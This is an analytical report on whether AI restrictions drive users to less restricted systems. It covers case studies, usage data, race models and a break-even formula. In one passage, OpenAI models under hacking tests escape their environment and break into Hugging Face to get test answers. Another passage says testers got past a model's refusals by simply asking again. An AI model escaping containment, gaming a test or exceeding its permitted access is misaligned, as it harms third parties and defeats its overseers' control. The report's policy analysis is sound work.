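People who can't get what they need from a restricted AI system may turn to a less restricted one, which is called displacement. When this happens, the restriction can still make the first system less useful while preventing little harm. For example, if Fable blocks a pharmacist's question about a toxic dose, the pharmacist might paste it, with the patient's details, into a chatbot that has no safeguards. The hospital may then get a worse answer and have a privacy breach.

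Some users who meet a block leave for another system, while others put up with it, do the work by hand, or find a way round it and keep using the same system. There is little evidence on how often each of these happens, and some of the best-known figures are less reliable than they seem.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face found an intrusion into part of its internal systems by an AI agent acting on its own. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, such as the keys that let one program use another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company shut the agent out and found no sign that it had tampered with public models and datasets.

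The company's staff had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to learn what the agent had done. They wanted language models to do most of the reading, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The staff first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

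The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, had released this open-weight model a month earlier. With its help, they finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company. The staff had tried commercial models first, so the block seems to have made them switch, though privacy alone might have been a good enough reason to use an open-weight model.

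When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an environment with no direct connection to the internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. To measure their full hacking ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers it uses in its products.

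Safeguards on commercial models therefore did nothing to stop this attack, and they slowed the defence. That is an unusually bad result for a restriction, but the safeguards may well stop other attackers who have to use the public products. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and check in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), saying that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access for every defender. His view is unsurprising, since his company's business depends on open models.

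OpenAI afterwards added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity and encouraged other defenders to apply. Joining a week earlier might have prevented the problem. But Hugging Face didn't name the providers whose safeguards had blocked it, so an exception from OpenAI may not cover all of them.

Few organisations could have switched as easily. Hugging Face's staff work with open-weight models every day and had the computers to run a large one. In a comment on the announcement, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for a company without that hardware. Such a company might have had to read the log by hand or pay outside specialists to do it. Even Hugging Face moved only one task to GLM-5.2, as far as its account shows, and it accepted help from OpenAI as soon as it was offered.

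### The suspension of Fable 5

One company's experience can't show how common this kind of switch is. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 seems a more promising source of evidence, because it affected every user of the model at once.

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its other models stayed available. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

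This resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event suddenly changes people's conditions and researchers compare their behaviour before and after. Some of the best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies and counts the tokens each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used those counts to calculate each company's share of the text that customers sent to models. The table adds Anthropic's estimated volume, which is its share multiplied by the total.

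| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens (trillions) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens (trillions) | DeepSeek's share | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 28.9% | 0% |
| 9–15, release and suspension | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 24.5% | 0% |
| 16–22, GLM-5.2 released | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 22.1% | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but the same figures allow a much milder reading. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, which came in the week of a major release, when many developers were presumably trying the new model. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic had lost 1.5 points and was handling over 20% more text. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, lost 6.8 points over the same period, although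 nobody had suspended its models.

If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its peak share of a growing market, the suspension cost it about 1 trillion tokens a week:

(0.207 × 32) − 5.6 ≈ 1.0

GLM was handling about 2.1 trillion by then, so even on this generous assumption more than half of its traffic must have come from somewhere else. (The zeros in the table also seem to leave out an older model, GLM-5.1, which had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the total.)

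The timing is a more serious problem. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension, and *Z.ai* (OpenRouter, 2026) says developers could start using it on OpenRouter on 16 June. Monday 15 June was therefore the only working day when Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 was not yet on OpenRouter. GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens that day, less than usual. The two GLM models together handled 262 billion on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday.

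So developers moved to GLM when its new model came out, not when Fable 5 disappeared. But the suspension may still have made the move larger. Some developers who missed Fable 5 might have been waiting for a good enough replacement, and GLM-5.2 was a strong candidate. According to Willison, it ranked second only to Fable 5 on a leaderboard for web programming. Separating the two effects would require following individual customers and comparing those who had used Fable 5 with those who hadn't.

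Developers were also moving to cheaper models long before June. According to OpenRouter figures in Quartz (2026), American companies sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026. Justin Summerville, an analyst at OpenRouter, told Quartz that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models had led the platform for 30 weeks in a row, so their lead began about six weeks before the suspension. The investor Tomasz Tunguz's charts of open models on OpenRouter show jumps with each cluster of launches, so a jump in mid-June would have been likely even without the suspension.

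Price explains much of the switching that people might attribute to safeguards. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* describes start-ups that switched to Chinese models because a cheaper model was good enough for their work. Many of them use these models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States.

A token count is also an imperfect measure of how many people switch. In tests that Willison quotes, GLM-5.2 produced 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. An agent usually rereads what it has written, so a wordy model can raise the count without doing more work. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites a broader measure from Ramp, which tracks its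 business customers' spending. Among those that paid for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, a much smaller shift than the one on OpenRouter.

The available figures don't show whether Fable 5's users came back. The data in *Quantitative Analysis* end as the model returns. Anthropic also brought it back with a stricter classifier and a cap on subscribers' usage, so any weak recovery might have reflected the new limits as much as lost trust. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter reached 63% in the first week of July, after Fable 5 had returned, and then settled at about 58%. By November, the two most used models on the platform were both from DeepSeek, not Z.ai.

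The suspension probably gave GLM-5.2 some extra users, but the data can't show how many. They are even weaker evidence about whether safeguards make users leave, because Anthropic withdrew the whole model, including all its harmless uses. A programmer who loses access to an assistant has a much stronger reason to look elsewhere than one whose assistant occasionally refuses a request.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

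Italy provides a cleaner comparison, because it lost access to ChatGPT while its neighbours kept it. The Italian data protection authority blocked the system over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied how the ban affected programmers. They collected the public activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April, stopping before the Easter holiday. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy:

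effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all four countries alike, such as people slowing down before Easter. The remaining difference is the effect of the ban, provided that Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same trend as those in the other countries. The next table shows the ban's estimated effects on a user's chance of producing any code on a given day and of closing an issue (marking a reported problem as dealt with).

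| Users | Average chance of producing code | Effect of the ban (percentage points) | Average chance of closing an issue | Effect of the ban (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 | 1.4% | −0.5 |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 | 0.9% | −0.2 |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 | 2.0% | −0.8 |

The ban's effect on the output of all users was too small to distinguish from zero, though they closed fewer issues. Less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something for two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The gain then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of the time gave beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix, although it may just have distracted them. Models write far better code now, so a similar ban today would probably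 have a different effect.

An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), made the much more dramatic claim that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. The chance that a user made a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The other measures of output showed no clear change, and releases recovered within days. The 2024 paper replaces this version and should be used instead.

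Both versions found that Italians looked for ways round the block. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs in Italy was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate it would have been without the ban, and over the week it averaged about 21 points higher. The index measures relative interest on a scale from 0 to 100, not the share of people searching. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9% through the type of connection that is hardest to block, but hardly at all through the ordinary type.

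These figures show that some people tried to evade the ban, but not what share of ChatGPT's users did. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use itself, and people use Tor for many other purposes. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so the ban may have been more effective in offices than at home.

The Italians who got around the ban went back to ChatGPT, with whatever safeguards OpenAI had built into it, rather than to a less restricted system. Others could have used Claude, Google's Bard or GitHub's programming assistant, none of which the ban covered. The ban is therefore good evidence of how quickly people react to losing a useful tool, but it reveals little about whether they would give up a safer system for a riskier one.

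### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Users of an open-weight model can avoid a new restriction by keeping the old version, without using a VPN or switching to a rival company. Users did this after Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in November 2022. The company had used a classifier to remove sexual images from the training data, partly because a model that can draw both children and sexual images can be made to combine them.

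Many users complained angrily that the new model drew bodies badly and could no longer imitate celebrities or the styles of particular artists. The filter caused some of this, because Stability AI had set it so strictly that it also removed many harmless pictures of people. The loss of artists' styles had more to do with a new component for interpreting the user's words, which had learned different associations with artists' names than the old one.

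Within two weeks Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a much looser filter. The company said it had listened to its users and that the new filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. But much of the community kept using and adapting version 1.5, which could produce the images the filter was meant to prevent.

This is a clearer case of displacement than the Italian ban, because users chose a less restricted system over a more restricted one and the developer made concessions. But the two changes happened together, so nobody can say how many users would have stayed if Stability AI had changed only the filter. A more precise classifier might have removed the sexual images and kept most of the ordinary images of people, leaving users with less to complain about.

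### Unapproved AI at work

Employers can restrict AI too, and surveys regularly report that employees ignore the rules. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell software to employers, and the results depend heavily on the questions asked and the people counted.

In late 2023, Salesforce surveyed more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries. Of those who used generative AI at work, 55% had used tools their employer hadn't approved and 40% had used tools their employer had banned. Only 28% of the workers used generative AI at work at all, though, so the share of all workers who had used a banned tool was

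0.28 × 0.40 ≈ 11%

Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries in early 2024 and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Some of them may have broken no rules, because their employer had no AI policy and provided no tools, though the figure is sometimes quoted as if all of them had. Microsoft also has an interest in a high figure, because it sells AI tools to employers, who are more likely to buy them if they think their staff are already using something worse.

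Software AG, another company that sells to large employers, surveyed 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Germany in 2024. It reported that 46% would keep using their own AI tools even if their employer banned those tools. Defiance is easy in an anonymous survey about a hypothetical ban, and workers might act differently if they could lose their jobs.

To find out whether bans work, researchers need to compare AI use in workplaces that ban it with use in similar workplaces that allow it. The headline figures from these surveys don't include that comparison. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came closer with surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024. Where employers encouraged the use of AI chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% elsewhere. In an earlier paper, they reported that employers' restrictions often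 held back workers who thought ChatGPT could make them more productive. Employers who encourage AI may run the kind of business where it is most useful, so their encouragement probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, these results suggest that workers pay at least some attention to what their employer wants.

A ban can greatly reduce use even if many people break it. Suppose that 60% of a hospital's staff would use a chatbot if the hospital allowed it, and 25% use one secretly after the hospital bans it. The ban has cut use by more than half, but it would look like a failure in a survey, because a quarter of the staff broke the rule and every AI user was acting without permission.

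Whether the hospital is any safer is another matter. Staff who use AI secretly are likely to do so on personal accounts, where the hospital can't keep records, choose the model or control what happens to patients' data. If secret use is *k* times as risky per person as open use, the ban reduces the total risk only when

25 × k < 60

which means that *k* must be below 2.4. A personal chatbot account might easily be more than 2.4 times as risky as a well-run hospital system, but it is unlikely to be that much worse than the same personal account used openly. The case for a ban is therefore weakest when the employer could provide a good approved tool instead.

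### What makes leaving likely

These cases are a biased sample, because a company that meets a block and gives up rarely publishes an account of it. They do suggest that users are more likely to leave under some conditions, most obviously when the restriction gets in the way of work they can't put off. Hugging Face had just had an intruder in its systems and needed to know which credentials were at risk. Fable 5's users, by contrast, had had access to the model for three days, too short a time for most of them to have built anything important on it. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research company Forrester making much the same point about businesses.

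Users also need a substitute that can do the blocked task. GLM-5.1 was available to anyone who missed Fable 5 on 15 June, but hardly anyone used it. Many people did use GLM-5.2 when it arrived on OpenRouter a day later. The substitute can be worse than the restricted system overall if it is good enough at the blocked task. Hugging Face, for example, only needed a model that could read a log. (The next section looks at how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones.) A developer can make leaving less attractive by offering a good substitute itself. If Fable passes a blocked question to a model that answers it well, the pharmacist has little reason to look for another company's chatbot.

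Switching systems is much easier for some users than for others. Tunguz (2025), summarizing OpenRouter's 2025 data, notes that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within the first month, as one would expect on a platform where trying another model takes minutes. A hospital that wanted to replace its pharmacy assistant would have to sign a new contract, connect the new system to its records and retrain its staff. It might keep a restricted assistant for years while individual pharmacists stop relying on it, since they can immediately open another chatbot on their phones. The hospital's usage figures might not show this if the pharmacists still used the assistant for everything except the blocked questions.

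The remaining condition is the lack of any way to get an exception, and it is the one the developer or employer can do most about. Hugging Face got trusted access only after it had finished much of the work with another model. An exception is useful in an emergency only if it is already in place or available within minutes. The hospital could let a senior pharmacist on call unlock toxicology questions for an hour, with a record of who asked and why. A pharmacist treating an overdose would lose a couple of minutes, and a would-be poisoner on the staff would have to explain the request to a colleague. If the only route were a three-week application, the pharmacist treating the overdose would probably use a less restricted system on a phone.

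## Will developers accept the cost while rivals offer unrestricted models?

A developer that loses users to a less restricted system has a reason to relax its own restrictions, as Stability AI did within two weeks. Its rivals then have the same reason. Developers can end up with weaker restrictions than any of them wanted, and this is harder to avoid when some rivals let anyone download their models' parameters.

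### Two companies and one block

Suppose two companies sell pharmacy assistants to hospitals, and both assistants block questions about lethal doses. Each company makes $100 million a year in profit. If one drops the block, some hospitals switch to its assistant, and it takes $20 million of yearly profit from its rival. But every unblocked assistant makes a poisoning more likely, and a scandal would make hospitals wary of both products. If this risk costs each company an average of $15 million a year for every unblocked assistant, the table shows one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

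| | Rival keeps the block | Rival drops the block |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the block | 100 | 65 |
| Company drops the block | 105 | 70 |

Whatever its rival does, the company earns $5 million more by dropping the block. If both companies reason this way, each earns $70 million when it could have earned $100 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If dropping the block wins a company G from its rival and costs it C through the added risk, it gains whenever

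G > C

The rival also loses C, but that loss doesn't enter the company's calculation.

Several changes would end the race. If courts made a company pay another $10 million a year on average for poisonings its assistant had helped with, being the only one to drop the block would leave it with $95 million, so it would keep the block. It would also keep the block if enough hospitals preferred a blocked assistant that G fell to $10 million, or if a rule fined either company more than $5 million a year for dropping it.

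The companies might both keep the block without outside help if each expects to compete with the other for years. A company that drops the block gains $5 million until its rival responds, then earns $30 million a year less than before. That loss deters the company only if it cares about later years and expects its rival to notice.

Competition can also favour safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the developer may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its investment brings.

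An unrestricted open-weight rival makes the race worse. A poisoner can use the open model anyway, so each company's block prevents less harm. If C falls from $15 million to $5 million for that reason, the reward for dropping the block rises from $5 million to $15 million. The open-weight developer also can't restore its safeguards in response to a rival's restraint, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

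### When a restriction gets more expensive

The example treats the cost of a restriction as fixed, but it can change as AI systems improve. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI risk, describes this with a safety tax function. For each level of capability C, let S(C) be the level of safety needed to avert the danger, with both measured by the total resources invested in them. The tax at that level is

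tax = S(C) / C

Some problems have a lasting solution. Error-correcting codes, for example, protect a signal from noise with little overhead, so S stops rising and the tax shrinks as C grows. Computer security, by contrast, needs continual work because new systems bring new ways to attack them. Cotton-Barratt expects the usual curve to combine the two, with a peak followed by a lower long-run tax. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He also notes that safety is a matter of degree, so there is a separate curve for each level of risk people will accept.

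Suppose the tax is 2% today, rises to 30% at the peak and then settles at 5%. A company that always spends 10% as much on safety as on capability would spend more than it needs to at first and far too little at the peak.

A restriction can become more expensive even if nobody changes it, as the blocks on biology research did when Fable became more capable than its fallback model. In the two-company example, if G rose from $5 million to $20 million while C stayed at $15 million, both companies would willingly keep the block at first and drop it later.

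A company's record when a restriction puts it at little disadvantage is weak evidence of what it will do when the disadvantage is large. Developers who want a binding agreement should probably sign it early, when each has less to lose. The disadvantage can also shrink, as it did when Anthropic's improved classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* connects this curve to competition by summarising a mathematical model, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which rivals divide their spending between safety and performance. If the rivals are identical and the cost of safety rises quickly with performance, cheaper computing makes them less safe. If the extra spending benefits safety more than performance, cheaper computing makes them safer.

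### Mathematical models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that only one team can win. Each of *n* teams has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

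Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

with safety capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 1.

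| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk in these cases. So does information about rivals' progress, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The main assumption is a single race in which the winner takes everything. But AI companies share a market and release new models every few months, so the percentages aren't forecasts.

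Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager and other researchers in which a company can raise performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance less risky, but it may also encourage companies to build more powerful systems, and competition can cancel out the whole benefit. A better biology classifier, for example, might lead a company to release a stronger AI model at the same overall risk. This result depends on companies being able to trade safety for performance. If more performance is already prohibitively expensive, a safety improvement always reduces risk.

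Safety also depends on how far apart the competitors are. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, safety tends to be higher when one competitor is far ahead, and can be especially low when the leader has only a small advantage, because those behind may cut safety to catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which concerns states, a laggard that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's previous move.

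Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint because the firms in their model can keep adjusting their speed. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. Once the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back to let safety knowledge catch up when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

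The risk needed for restraint can be alarmingly high. Take the simple case in which the disaster rate λ is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, and racing together raises both firms' profits at a rate *k*. Starting level with safety, the firms do better by keeping pace with it than by racing forever only if

λ ≥ (1 − g)k

If *g* is 0.5 and *k* is 20% a year, λ must be at least 10% a year. At 8%, two firms interested only in profit would do better by racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms nothing beyond their future profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms had to bear some of society's losses.

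They also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their latest systems, the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. The results differ because a firm in the newer model can respond when it sees a rival speed up. That seems closer to how companies set restrictions, which they can revise with every release.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research group Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. It counted an open model as having caught up once the model's score was no longer significantly lower. The lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher.

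Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. But developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on those with private questions.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model Hugging Face used after its break-in, matched closed models from four to six months earlier. For hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has an October estimate for the next version, GLM-5.3.

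| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| CAISI, July | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | About 4 |
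| AISI, July | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6–7 |

Four months is therefore at the low end. The true lag may be longer still, because leading companies don't always release their strongest models.

### What four months of delay can do

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January with its hacking skills blocked, and an equally skilled open-weight model appears on 1 May. Anyone who can run the open model and remove its safeguards then has those skills, so the block delayed them by four months. If closed developers keep restricting each new model, these attackers stay about four months behind, which helps only if defenders use the time.

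Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out what that requires. Defenders who get early access must put their protection in place before the public release and before skilled attackers find another route to the same capability. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ and the release comes after τ years, Commey's assumptions give a chance of success of

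μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's baseline value for λ, 0.95, which was assumed rather than measured. At that value, attackers need just over a year on average.

| Time until public release | Defenders need 2 months on average | Defenders need 6 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 20% | 7% |
| Four months | 78% | 42% |

A hospital that takes six months to update its software would therefore probably miss a four-month window. Publishing a fix before users receive it can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

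Open-weight developers can lengthen the delay by restricting their own releases. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and contrasts this temporary hold with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough time to fix some serious flaws, but not enough for most organisations to install the fixes.

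### Who loses more from the delay?

Restrictions can slow defenders more than the attackers they are meant to stop. A government agency or a large criminal group can steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options. In Commey's baseline, 61% of skilled attackers but only 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. Releasing the model immediately would therefore raise access by 39 percentage points among attackers and 50 among defenders.

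Hugging Face's experience fits this argument. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Some users also need a model that no company can monitor. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) gives the example of a dissident planning a protest, whose questions to a hosted chatbot could reach the authorities through a legal request or a spy. Gladstein adds that users generally have to pay for hosted models by credit card, which excludes many people living under authoritarian governments. But he concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need.

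Commey does not conclude that companies should release everything. An opportunist with little money or skill may have no substitute for an unreleased model, so release could raise that person's access from almost nothing to 100%. Even removable safeguards may deter some of these people. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls Delangue's claim overstated and points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

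Hacking, however, is becoming easier for the opportunists whom difficulty used to deter. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with that model and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for the older closed models. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder. The case for delay is probably stronger for biological weapons, because an attacker still needs a laboratory after getting the information.

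### Rules that bind everyone

A shared rule removes the competitive pressure only if it binds the rivals that customers would switch to. The White House's new framework for reviewing the hacking risks of some leading closed models is voluntary, and The Next Web reports that it so far doesn't cover open-source models. It therefore does little to stop customers from leaving a closed company for an unrestricted open model. The US government considered banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

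*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle option between a ban and free release, in which developers would have to tie each release to concrete safety tests and withhold models that failed. If this became law, it would directly restrict open-weight developers, but one country could only partly enforce it. Of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026, eight were open-weight, and seven of those came from China. An American law could stop companies in the United States from hosting a dangerous foreign model, but it could hardly stop people from downloading it.

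Rules that only require disclosure leave developers free to drop a restriction. In the two-company example, requiring each company to publish what its assistant blocks wouldn't by itself change any number in the table. It could still help if hospitals used the information to choose the safer product, or if each company kept the block because it knew its rival would notice the removal.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies expressed support and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. That risk depends on how much it costs to comply with a rule. If proving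 that an AI pharmacy assistant is safe cost $30 million a year, a company earning $100 million could pay, but a newcomer earning $20 million would have to leave the market even if its assistant were safer.

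## How could the trade-off be measured?

A restriction can make one AI system safer but increase total harm if enough users move to a system where they do more damage. Measuring the trade-off therefore requires testing the restricted system and finding out what happens to the users who leave it.

### The break-even share

Let *u* be the average harm per user before the restriction, *r* the average for users who stay afterwards, and *a* the average for users who move to an alternative, with *a* greater than *r*. If a share *x* of users leave, the new average is

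(1 − x)r + xa

The restriction reduces total harm if this is below *u*, which means that

x < (u − r) / (a − r)

Suppose that u = 10, r = 2 and a = 20. The limit is then 8/18, or about 44%. If more users than that leave, the restriction does more harm than good, even though it cuts harm by 80% among those who stay.

If *a* is only 10, the same as before the restriction, the limit rises to 100%. Even if every user left, total harm would only return to its old level. Displacement can therefore make things worse overall only if the alternative is more dangerous than the original system was without the restriction. (The earlier example of a hospital that bans chatbots is the same calculation with *r* set to zero.)

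For some users *a* is probably high, especially if they move to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do this. Such a model might greatly increase the harm a poisoner does without changing the harm a pharmacist does. The report adds that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so the people who leave could also raise *r*.

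The formula leaves out lost benefits. If each user who stays also loses useful work worth 3 units, and those who leave lose nothing because they can do the work elsewhere, the limit falls from 44% to 33%:

(10 − 2 − 3) / (20 − 2 − 3) ≈ 33%

### Why averages mislead

Most users do almost no harm, but a few may do a great deal. The next table splits 1,000 hypothetical users into two groups, with numbers chosen to keep the overall averages at about 10, 2 and 20.

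| | Ordinary users | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 990 | 10 |
| Harm per user before the restriction | 1 | 900 |
| Harm per user who stays | 1 | 100 |
| Harm per user on the alternative | 2 | 1,800 |

Total harm now depends mostly on who leaves, not how many.

| Situation | Share of users who leave | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | – | 9,990 |
| Restriction, and everyone stays | 0% | 1,990 |
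| Restriction, and half the ordinary users leave | 49.5% | 2,485 |
| Restriction, and all the malicious users leave | 1% | 18,990 |

The restriction cuts harm by three quarters in the case where 49.5% of users leave, but nearly doubles it in the case where 1% leave. Based on the averages, one would expect the restriction to fail in the first case and succeed easily in the second. If all the ordinary users stay, the restriction increases harm once five of the ten malicious users leave.

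Malicious users may well leave first, since the restriction is aimed at them, but skilled attackers and opportunists may respond differently from each other. Commey models the two groups separately and compares four ways of releasing a model under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 7.7% of combinations when the assumptions varied within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied within wide ones. The best way to release a model therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

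The harm from rare catastrophes is even harder to measure. If a system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster causing 10 million units of harm, the expected harm is 10,000 units a year, slightly more than all the harm in the example before the restriction. A one-year study would almost certainly record no disaster, whether or not the restriction had halved the risk. A company therefore has to rely on expert judgement and on tests of what the system would enable people to do, and it should report this estimate separately from what it learns from usage data.

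### Measuring unnecessary access

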